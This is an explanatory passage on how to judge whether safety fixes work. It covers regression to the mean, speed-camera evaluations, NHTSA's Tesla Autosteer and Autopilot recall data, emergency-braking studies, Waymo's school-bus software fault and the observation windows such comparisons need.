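Operators often add a safety measure because something has just gone wrong, which makes regression to the mean likely. Suppose the invented fleet has 20 depots of 20 robots, running v1 in the busy season, and depots average eight incidents every four weeks. One depot has 14, so the operator installs the layer there, and in the next four weeks it has seven. Incidents have halved, but the depot would probably have had fewer than 14 without the layer.

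The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer developed a widely used correction based on empirical Bayes, a method that combines a site's own count with the average of similar sites. With *x* for the site's count, *μ* for the average of the similar sites and *V* for the variance of their true long-run levels, the expected count without the layer is

$$\hat m=w\mu+(1-w)x,\qquad w=\frac{\mu}{\mu+V}$$

Suppose the 20 depots' monthly incident counts have a mean of 8 and a variance of 12. Chance alone would produce a variance about equal to the mean, so the remaining 4 reflects lasting differences between depots. One depot had 14 incidents in the month before the layer was added and 7 in the month after. The weight on the average is 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3, so the depot's expected count without the layer is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. Of the seven fewer incidents, regression to the mean accounts for four and the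 layer for three, an estimated 30% of the expected count. A count of seven typically varies by about 2.6, so the estimate for one depot is very uncertain.

Incidents at the depot would have fallen from 14 to about 10 even without the safety layer. In a typical month, one or two of the 20 depots would have 14 or more incidents, so an operator who always treats the worst depot will keep concluding that its measures work, even if they have no effect. A longer baseline reduces the problem. With a year of records for the depot, adjusted for the season, the weight on the other depots would fall to about 1/7. If the bad month affected the whole fleet, the operator would have no unaffected depots to compare with and would have to rely on the fleet's earlier months.

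Deciding which sites are similar is often hard. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) quotes an analyst who said, "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" Suppose the depot in the example has a steep crossing, and depots with such crossings average ten incidents a month, with the same variance between them. The expected count would then be 11.1, and the layer would have prevented 37% of incidents. Using the average of all depots would exaggerate regression to the mean and understate the layer's benefit.

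### Speed cameras in Britain

Britain's national camera programme required sites to have had a minimum number of collisions in recent years. Those years often overlapped with the baseline period that researchers later used to evaluate the cameras, so regression to the mean was almost unavoidable.

The official evaluation by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, in *The national safety camera programme* (2005), covered 38 areas. After allowing for the long-term trend, it found 22% fewer injury collisions at camera sites and 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured. An appendix applied the empirical Bayes method to 216 urban sites. Some had fixed cameras, while at others a mobile camera was present only part of the time. Allsop reports the reductions before and after the correction, and from those it is possible to work out what happened to every 100 collisions expected from the baseline and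 the trend:

| Type of site and collision | Removed by regression to the mean | Prevented by cameras | Still occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all injury collisions | 2.6 | 16.2 | 81.2 |
| Fixed, fatal or serious | 20.1 | 18.8 | 61.1 |
| Mobile, all injury collisions | 8.2 | 17.8 | 74.0 |
| Mobile, fatal or serious | 41.3 | 10.3 | 48.4 |

At mobile sites, four fifths of the apparent fall in fatal and serious collisions was regression to the mean. The correction matters more for serious collisions, probably because each site has so few that chance affects the count more.

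Allsop thinks the correction went too far. The comparison average came from all main roads with similar speed limits in six counties, adjusted for traffic, length and junctions. Engineers and police officers chose the camera sites from places with a history of speed-related collisions, so those sites were probably more dangerous than average even in the long run. The 216 sites were also unrepresentative, because two thirds of the fixed-camera sites were in Staffordshire, where cameras had unusually poor results.

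A simpler check, which doesn't require choosing similar sites, is to look at the years before the baseline. In several areas that could supply the data, camera sites had 757 fatal or serious collisions or casualties in the three years before the baseline and 910 during it. If the sites had followed the national trend, the number would have fallen to about 681. The baseline was therefore unusually bad, and an estimate of what to expect without cameras should be about 25% lower than one based on the baseline alone. These areas were not representative either, and some of the rise may have been a lasting deterioration. A robot operator could make the same check using the months before the one that prompted it to install the layer.

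Measured speeds provide another check on how much the cameras did. Research on many roads suggests that deaths and serious injuries vary with roughly the cube of average speed. At fixed urban sites, average speed fell by 16%, which would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 41%. At mobile urban sites, it fell by only 3.5%, which would reduce them by about 10%. After adjusting for trend, deaths and serious injuries at mobile urban sites fell by 35%, which seems too much for the cameras to have caused alone.

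After weighing this evidence, Allsop estimated that cameras reduced deaths and serious injuries by 35–40% at fixed urban sites and 15–30% at mobile urban ones. He estimated that they had prevented around 1,000 deaths and serious injuries in a year, compared with 1,745 in the official evaluation. According to the RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives*, his 2010 analysis of later years had suggested a reduction of about 43% near cameras, but a 2013 analysis, after a correction, put it at about 22%. The two analyses mostly used different areas, which may explain some of the gap.

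Drivers can also avoid roads with cameras, which reduces collisions there without making anyone safer. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) therefore estimated the effects of lower speeds and lower traffic separately, and also allowed for trend and regression to the mean. A fleet has the same problem if its route planner starts avoiding crossings where the layer often stops the robots. Incidents at those crossings would fall even if each trip across were as dangerous as before.

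### Bayesian methods with few treated vehicles

Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior, a summary of earlier evidence and its uncertainty. Suppose bench tests suggest a safety layer prevents 10% of incidents, with a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and a small field comparison suggests 39%, with a standard error of 0.3. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined estimate of 20%. The prior makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate will still be biased if the field comparison also includes the effect of a new policy.

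Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation*, tried three Bayesian methods on a total of 1,364 cars driven by customers. For the first method, matching, they installed new energy-management software on 38 cars leased to employees and observed 1,100 cars with the old software. They then matched cars from the two groups by propensity scores based on 14 recorded features, such as trip distance and outside temperature.

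Two ways of matching balanced the scores almost equally well, but they gave estimated changes in fuel consumption of −0.024 and −0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 38 cars in each matched group, chance alone would typically move such a difference by about 0.03, so neither result is good evidence that the software saved fuel. Matching also balances only the 14 features the researchers recorded, and employees may drive differently from other customers in ways those features don't capture.

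The second method, difference-in-differences, was used to evaluate battery software whose performance depends on the weather. Energy use per kilometre rose from 0.257 to 0.276 in the treated cars as temperatures fell, so a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the increase to the software. Energy use rose by the same amount in the untreated cars, from 0.277 to 0.296, so before any further adjustment the software appeared to have made no difference.

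The third method, regression discontinuity, suits software that starts to act at a threshold, such as a speed or trip distance. If a robot's safety layer acted only above 1.5 metres per second, the operator could compare incident rates just below and just above that speed. A sudden drop at the threshold would suggest that the layer prevents incidents there, though perhaps not at much higher speeds. The comparison fails if the layer slows robots below the threshold before they hit something, because the operator would then count those incidents as ones where the layer was inactive.

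Liu and colleagues again measured fuel and energy use. For incidents, which are much rarer, the prior would have more influence on the result.

### The claim about Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, opened after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, without finding a defect. The agency also reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. That drop looked like strong evidence for the driving aid.

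The agency counted 86 airbag-deployment crashes over 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million miles) and 192 over 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million miles). It didn't publish these counts with the claim. Quality Control Systems, an American data-analysis company, requested the data, had to sue for them, and got them nearly two years after the announcement.

In Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the company found that most of the 43,781 cars had incomplete mileage records. Almost all of them fall into four groups:

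| Mileage information | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap around the installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading around the installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles, which inflated the earlier crash rate. For 8,881 other cars, the agency left out the miles driven between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it, nearly 60 million in total. Whether the crash rate in this group rose or fell depends on when those miles were driven. It rose by about 60% after installation if they all came before it, and fell by 77% if they all came after.

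Only the 5,714 cars with complete records allow a direct comparison. Their rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles, a 59% increase. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 1.04 to 2.43, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

That still doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes. These cars were only 13% of the total and were not a random sample. The data could include cars wrecked beyond repair after Autosteer became available but not those wrecked before, which makes the earlier period look safer. The cars were also older in the later period, and the roads, seasons and drivers may have changed. Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings on some cars partway through the earlier period, which would bias the comparison in Autosteer's favour.

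The data may also contain errors. Quality Control Systems fitted a regression to the 5,714 cars and found that airbag deployments were less likely with more miles driven. Cars being off the road for repairs might explain this, but so might bad mileage records. The company said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

Even with accurate mileage data, the study would have measured the effect of installing Autosteer rather than using it. Its crash rates included all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver had switched Autosteer on. This is a reasonable way to measure what happens when a carmaker releases such a feature, because it includes any change in how people drive when the feature is off. But it makes a 40% fall hard to attribute to the steering itself. If drivers used Autosteer for a quarter of their miles and those miles were as dangerous as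 the rest, preventing every crash in them would lower the total by only 25%.

Comparing miles with and without the system in use creates a different problem, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Insurance Journal reports Tesla's own figures for the end of 2018 as one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million without it. If drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, those miles would have had fewer crashes even without it.

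NHTSA requested data only on Teslas with Autopilot, though it could also have requested data on the same models without Autopilot and used those cars as a comparison group. In May 2018 the agency called its own comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. By then Tesla had cited the 40% figure in public statements, including one after a driver using Autopilot died in California.

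### Emergency braking and missing mileage

Studies of automatic emergency braking often have no mileage figures at all. They use induced exposure, which replaces mileage with crashes that the system should not affect. If a car with emergency braking spends twice as long in traffic, other drivers should run into the back of it about twice as often. The number of times equipped cars were struck from behind can therefore show how much they were on the road. With *S* for crashes in which the car struck the vehicle in front and *C* for crashes in which another vehicle struck it from behind,

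$$\text{reduction}=1-\frac{S_{\text{equipped}}/C_{\text{equipped}}}{S_{\text{unequipped}}/C_{\text{unequipped}}}$$

A robot operator could use collisions in which a cyclist rides into a parked robot as a comparison, since the layer shouldn't affect them. Suppose robots without the layer have 100 incidents that it might prevent and 50 of these collisions, while robots with the layer have 72 and 40. The robots with the layer have 28% fewer incidents that it might prevent, but they also have 20% fewer cyclist collisions, which suggests that they were outside less. The estimated effect of the layer is 1 − (72/40)/(100/50), a 10% reduction in the incidents it might prevent.

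PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, applied this method to crashes in 16 American states in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). The study counted 115,248 striking and 364,432 struck cars with emergency braking, and 467,649 striking and 618,350 struck cars without it. The formula gives a reduction of 58%. After adjusting for factors such as driver age, weather and model year, the estimate was 49%, with a confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The adjustment changed the estimate by 9 percentage points, far more than the 2-point width of the interval, which covers only chance variation.

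The method also assumes that emergency braking doesn't affect how often other cars hit the equipped one from behind. The Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents that were someone else's fault, so this assumption isn't safe for every braking system. If emergency braking made equipped cars 10% more likely to be struck, the true reduction in striking crashes would be 44%, and the extra struck crashes would make the system look better even though they are a harm.

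PARTS estimated a 46% reduction for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023, and attributes the improvement to advances in emergency braking. Summarising a later study of injury crashes, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, similarly cites better sensors and algorithms and closer integration with other assistance features. Those are plausible causes, but newer cars can also differ in their tyres, headlights, weight and buyers. The study found that emergency braking was about 4% more effective for every 1,000 pounds less a car weighed, so a change in the average weight of new cars could hide or exaggerate progress in the braking system.

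Newer cars also have fewer crashes in general, and almost all recent ones have emergency braking, so there are few recent cars without it for comparison. PARTS therefore estimated how crash risk changed across model years 2015–2019 and assumed that the same trend continued from 2020. The two reductions leave 54 and 48 of every 100 crashes, and 48 is 11% lower than 54. An error of about 11% in the assumed trend could therefore produce the whole apparent improvement or hide a real one twice as large. The finding that emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes is much more secure, because a modest error in the trend could not account for a reduction of nearly half.

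As with Autosteer, the study recorded which systems each car had when it left the factory, not whether the driver had switched them off. For lane-keeping systems, it found single-digit reductions in crashes where a car left the road, and suggests that the reductions may be small partly because drivers turn the systems off.

### When the reporting rules change

The number of reported incidents can also change abruptly because the definition of a reportable incident changed. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. On June 16, 2025, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* replaced the April 2023 version. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the new version kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting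 duties.

According to ASA, an American trade association for car repairers, companies no longer have to report automated-vehicle crashes below a $1,000 threshold. This lowers the count of reported crashes from the date of the change, even if the vehicles crash just as often. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) notes that a company need not report a crash that another company has already reported, so a count of reports would fall even if the number of crashes did not. The reporting deadline also went from one day to five, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, so data downloaded just after a month ends may miss more of that month's last crashes than before.

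Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the amendment for dropping some reports without properly addressing under-reporting by companies. A company's reported crash rate can therefore still rise just because the company gets better at finding its own crashes.

Suppose a regulator introduced a damage threshold for reporting delivery robot incidents, and a quarter of the invented fleet's 40 weekly incidents under v1 fell below it. Reports would drop to 30 a week. If the operator installed a useless layer in the same week, an interrupted time series would show a sudden, lasting 25% fall that could be mistaken for the layer's effect. The operator can avoid this error by applying the new threshold to the old incidents too, provided its records include the cost of the damage. Alternatively, it can count only incidents serious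 enough to be reportable under both rules.

A comparison fleet under the same reporting rules corrects for a change in those rules only if it has a similar share of minor incidents. Suppose a new reporting threshold excludes 40% of incidents in the fleet with the safety layer but only 20% in the comparison fleet. Reports would drop to 60% of their earlier level in the first fleet and 80% in the second, so a layer with no effect would appear to prevent 25% of incidents.

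## Recall investigations of software fixes

In the United States, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. For software, the remedy is usually an update that reaches nearly every affected vehicle within weeks or months, so few unpatched vehicles remain for comparison. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation of whether the remedy was adequate. It then has to judge the fix mainly from the incidents it learns about, while the company keeps releasing other updates.

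### How an old feature began to misfire

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the feature caused no problem at stopped school buses until a software release of August 20, 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

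The fault came from an interaction between the feature and the new prediction method. The feature was harmless with the old method, so a test of it in July would have found nothing wrong. The new method would presumably have been harmless without the feature. Waymo could probably have fixed the fault by going back to the old method, but it instead changed the feature's priority so that a car stays where it is for a school bus, even if the car seems to be in the way.

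Waymo deployed this fix between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule. The same release contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, so even if violations had ended on November 17, that would have been evidence only that the release as a whole worked. Cars with the old and new software shared the roads for 12 days, but the Austin school district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior Around School*. At that rate, Austin would have had only two or three violations during the rollout, too few to compare the two versions.

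Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on November 14. By November 20, the Austin district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. The other seven may have had different causes, or the district and Waymo may have counted differently. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 on. If any of those came before the August release, this fault did not cause them, and the fix may not have prevented similar ones.

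### Violations after the update

Austin's record is unusually useful because the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district therefore detected violations the same way before and after Waymo changed its software.

The district complained on November 20 that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of November 5 about the updates. The rollout continued until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence against the fix because it happened after the rollout ended. The district's police chief told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025), that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly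 a minute when the car passed it, while students were boarding.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test. It could reproduce the buses' lights and stop arms, but probably not much of the traffic around a real bus stop.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, 19 in about 13 weeks and then five in the next eight. The rate per calendar week fell by 57%, but if three of those eight weeks were school holidays, the rate per school week fell by only about a third. With so few violations, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the later school-week rate to the earlier one runs from 0.26 to 1.83, so the true rate could have dropped by about three quarters or risen by about four fifths. These figures also don't account for how often Waymo's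 cars met a stopped bus.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes one of the later violations in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, a school bus was picking up students on a four-lane street in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

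On this account, the car stopped and sent a question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. The software did not determine on its own that the car was in the bus's way, but it contributed because its uncertainty about a bus with flashing lights triggered the question. If the November release made such questions more frequent, the violation was partly a side effect of the fix, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

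The January violation had a new cause, so it is weak evidence about whether Waymo fixed the fault described in the recall, though the cause made no difference to the students at the bus stop. NHTSA needs to count both the violations caused by the original fault and all violations regardless of cause. If it counted only the first kind, a company could call each of its fixes a success while its cars kept passing buses.

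### Two claims about the same fix

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that, according to the opening document, most of the incidents NHTSA found in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo's response, reported in Reuters's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), is compatible with this. The company said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

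NHTSA's claim is about a share of incidents, which depends on the length of each period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete. The length of the period after the fix depends on when NHTSA's list of incidents ends, and that date is not in the published accounts. The table uses rough counts of school weeks and assumes that the cars met the same number of buses each week and that NHTSA heard of the same proportion of violations throughout.

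| If the list ends in | School weeks after the fix | A majority after the fix means that the weekly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 5 | rose by more than 80% |
| Late February 2026 | 12 | fell by less than 25%, or rose |
| Late May 2026 | 23 | fell by less than 61%, or rose |
| Early November 2026 | 35 | fell by less than 74%, or rose |

So the same sentence could describe a fix that removed 70% of violations or a release that made them more common. The counts would help, but NHTSA marked both its total and the number reported by Waymo as confidential. Bot Mutiny reports that the only figure in the public summary is eight citations from the Austin district.

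Even if the risk per encounter stayed the same, a growing fleet would also produce more violations after the fix. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A later NHTSA recall report (2026) lists 3,791 driverless-capable systems in April 2026. But the query covers slightly fewer vehicles than the 3,067 in the original recall. If NHTSA counted incidents only for those vehicles, fleet growth matters less, though each vehicle may have driven more.

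Detection of violations probably improved as well. NHTSA's first investigation began with a single media report about a car in Atlanta. Once schools, police and reporters were watching for Waymo's cars, the agency would have learned of a larger share of violations outside Austin.

Waymo chose March as the starting point for its claim knowing that no citations had followed, but so long a gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance at the old rate. Roughly 23 school weeks passed between the start of March and early November 2026. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 34 in that time. With no events in 23 weeks, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/23, or 0.13 a week, more than 90% below the old rate.

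That calculation assumes that Waymo's claim is complete, that Austin's cameras and police kept working as before, and that the cars still drove there at school times. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads during those hours, and Waymo refused in 2025. If Waymo later changed its routes, citations would have fallen without any change in how the cars behave at a bus. Somebody also has to record a violation before a citation can be issued. The first known case of the fault, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

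Even a real fall in violations since March would not show that the November fix worked, because the fall began more than three months after the fix, leaving time for further releases and better training of remote assistants. In fact, Waymo's claim makes NHTSA's more damaging to the November fix. If violations stopped at the end of February, the post-fix incidents all happened within about 12 school weeks. For a majority of the incidents to have happened in so short a time, the weekly rate must have fallen by less than a quarter, unless exposure or detection grew. Most likely, the November release was not enough and something later helped, but the public record does not show what.

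NHTSA aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports," according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

### Tesla's five-part remedy

Tesla's recall 23V838 of December 2023 covered about two million cars with Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with adaptive cruise control. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened recall query RQ24009 in April 2024.

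The remedy bundled five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes in a letter to Tesla:

| Change | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two, so that an accidental steering movement switches off cruise control as well as steering | Drivers who turned it on in a menu |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the motorway | Drivers using Autopilot there |
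| Closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts | All Autopilot users |
| One-week suspension for repeated inattention | Drivers with three or five forced switch-offs, depending on the cabin camera |
| Larger warnings, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

NHTSA opened the query after counting 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car struck something in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and five followed an accidental steering movement that switched off Autosteer but left cruise control running. The remedy therefore did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but without mileage data we can't tell whether such crashes became rarer.

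The single-pull option should prevent crashes like the last five, but Tesla left it off by default in cars that received the update in the field. If none of the five drivers had turned it on, their crashes are evidence against making the fix optional, but they aren't evidence of how well it works when drivers use it.

NHTSA also tested the remedy at its research centre. When the cabin camera was covered, the agency could not identify any difference in how driver warnings began under the old and new software. This is more direct evidence than the crash count, because warnings that start at the same point are unlikely to make a driver look up sooner. The result applies only when the camera is covered, and not to the suspensions or the larger warnings.

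Meanwhile, Tesla released what NHTSA calls non-remedy updates. One was meant to reduce crashes from aquaplaning, when a car slides on standing water, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left the updates out of it. The updates also make the recall's effect harder to measure, because if crashes on slippery roads fell in 2024, the aquaplaning update might have caused the drop. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, so the remedy was not the same in all recalled cars throughout.

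The effects of some parts of such a bundle can still be separated. Only the Model 3 and Model Y received larger warnings, so an analyst could compare the change in their crash rate with the change for the Model S and Model X, assuming parallel trends. The single-pull option is harder to assess because drivers who search a menu for a safety setting are probably more careful than those who don't. The stricter checks off the motorway and the closer monitoring after activation arrived in the same cars at the same time, so separating their effects would require testing each one alone.

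### A comparison from weekly mileage

In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much better data than the mileage behind the agency's 2017 claim about Autosteer. Tesla had to report the miles driven with Autopilot on for each week from December 12, 2023, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also had to report whether the car in each crash had the remedy at the time. Because cars installed the update at different times, these figures would allow a staggered comparison.

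The division into weeks matters. In this invented example, the remedy prevents a fifth of crashes, and ice raises everyone's crash rate by half in the second month:

| Period | Million miles with remedy | Crashes with remedy | Million miles without remedy | Crashes without remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | 20 | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| Weeks 5–8 (icy) | 80 | 48 | 20 | 15 |

Within each month, the crash rate is 20% lower with the remedy (0.60 instead of 0.75 per million miles in the icy month, and 0.40 instead of 0.50 in the other). The totals don't show this reduction, with 56 crashes in 100 million miles with the remedy and 55 in 100 million without it, because most of the miles with the remedy came in the icy month.

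To combine the periods without mixing them, analysts can use the Mantel–Haenszel rate ratio. With *A* and *M* for crashes and miles with the remedy in period *t*, and *a* and *m* for those without it,

$$\text{rate ratio}=\frac{\sum_t A_t\,m_t/(M_t+m_t)}{\sum_t a_t\,M_t/(M_t+m_t)}$$

For the table, this is (6.4 + 9.6)/(8 + 12) = 0.80, the correct answer.

The comparison would have weaknesses even with perfect records. Owners who install updates late may drive differently from other owners, although NHTSA also requested each car's installation date, which would let analysts compare the same cars before and after installation. NHTSA did not request mileage by firmware version, so analysts could separate the remedy's effects from those of other updates only if the other updates reached cars at clearly different times.

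The third weakness is that crashes during a driver's suspension from Autopilot would not count. NHTSA counted a crash as relevant only if Autopilot had been on 30 seconds before it or later, and a driver suspended for inattention drives manually for a week. Autopilot's crash rate could therefore fall because its least attentive users were driving manually, even if they crashed just as often. NHTSA also asked for manual miles in its letter, but not separately for cars with and without the remedy, and it did not ask for a list of manual crashes.

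The first months also provide most of the useful comparison. By the middle of 2024, 1,917,593 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the remedy, leaving 5.6% without it (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2025). By the end of 2025, 1.2% still lacked it (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). Cars that go two years without an update are probably unusual in other ways, such as being off the road.

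Tesla's answers were due in July 2024. NHTSA does not appear to have published a comparison from them or a decision closing the query.

During a separate investigation into crashes in fog and other poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that its newer software would have prevented three of nine crashes, according to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to sell* (2026). Like a replay of past incidents alone, this case-by-case check would miss any crashes that the software causes.

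### Complaints about unexpected braking

NHTSA decided another Tesla case without separating the causes. In February 2022 it began investigating sudden slowing in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers using cruise control or Autopilot reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour on the motorway with nothing ahead.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, with no crashes or injuries. Incidents had dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports NHTSA's view that software updates from early 2022 appeared to have had the intended effect.

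The timing only partly supports that view. According to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* (2026), there had been 314 complaints when the investigation opened. If the later yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 more arrived between February 2022 and the end of 2023, mostly after the updates. Many of those may have described older events. But the updates from early 2022 do not easily explain why complaints fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025.

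The number of complaints also depends on publicity and how owners respond to the problem, not only on how often cars brake. Complaints rose from 99 to 314 in the seven weeks before the investigation opened, and publicity is a likelier reason for much of that rise than a sudden change in the cars. Later, owners may have got used to the problem, stopped using cruise control or seen no point in complaining again. Tesla's reports outnumbered complaints to NHTSA by about 22 to one, so a small change in drivers' willingness to write to the agency could change its count considerably.

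*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints rose after both a 2021 braking recall and Tesla's switch that year from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Someone who knew only about the recall might have concluded that it made the braking worse.

Closing the case was still reasonable. Thousands of reports with no crash are good evidence that the events were rarely dangerous, whichever update reduced them. NHTSA had to decide whether the remaining risk justified further action, which did not require knowing how much of the fall each update caused. When NHTSA closed a similar investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a parked car with nobody at the wheel, it cited the low number and severity of incidents after six updates and added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. The same reasoning would be hard to apply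 to Waymo's cars around school buses, where they had also hit nobody but a single collision could kill a child.

### The data a regulator would need

For the school-bus fix, exposure should be the number of times a car met a stopped school bus with its signals on, broken down by week, city and software version. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, so Waymo evidently has a way to count them. The violation count must cover the same places as the encounter count.

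Waymo could find violations by applying one fixed rule to all its driving logs from before the August release until now. If this search finds every violation that Austin's bus cameras recorded, its counts for cities without bus cameras become more believable.

Someone outside the company also needs to assign a cause to each violation, using definitions fixed in advance. The car may have classified itself as blocking the bus, failed to recognise the signals, or followed a wrong answer from an assistant. For violations caused by wrong answers, NHTSA would need the number of questions about school buses that assistants answered and the share they got wrong, before and after the fix.

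Replay could separate the effects of the changes in the November release. Suppose engineers re-run 10,000 logged encounters, and the August software passes the bus in 30 of them, the same software with only the priority change in 12, and the full November release in six. The priority change then prevents 18 violations, and the other improvements prevent six more. Replay suits this fault because the main question is whether a stopped car starts moving, and the simulation can follow the recording until it does. Replay does not include the remote assistants, but Waymo could show them recorded scenes and count their mistakes.

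A company can also make its next fix easier to evaluate by sending the essential change to every car at once and adding the other improvements a few weeks later, first in a randomly chosen half of the fleet. No car would keep the known fault for the sake of the measurement, and comparing the two halves would show the effect of the other improvements. NHTSA would still need the encounter counts and the replay to estimate the effect of the essential change, because every car would receive it at the same time.

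## What goes wrong when the observation window is short

The eight weeks after Waymo's school-bus fix were too short to show whether violations had become rarer. An operator can avoid that problem by calculating in advance the observation window it needs, which is how long it must count incidents before drawing a conclusion.

### How many weeks a comparison takes

If incidents happen independently of each other, their number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Comparing robots with and without the safety layer then takes about

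$$\text{weeks}=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\ln R)^2}\left(\frac{1}{m_0}+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the expected weekly incidents without and with the layer, and *R* is the ratio of the two incident rates. The first *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. The square of their sum is 7.85.

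In the invented fleet's busy season, an even split under v1 gives 20 incidents a week without the layer and 14 with it, so *R* is 0.70 and the required observation window is 7.5 weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, all at busy-season rates.

| Policy and holdout | Weeks | Weeks if half of incidents come in pairs | Extra incidents in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, half the fleet | 7.5 | 11 | 45 |
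| v1, a tenth of the fleet | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| v2, half the fleet | 124 | 187 | 149 |
| v2, a tenth of the fleet | 331 | 496 | 79 |

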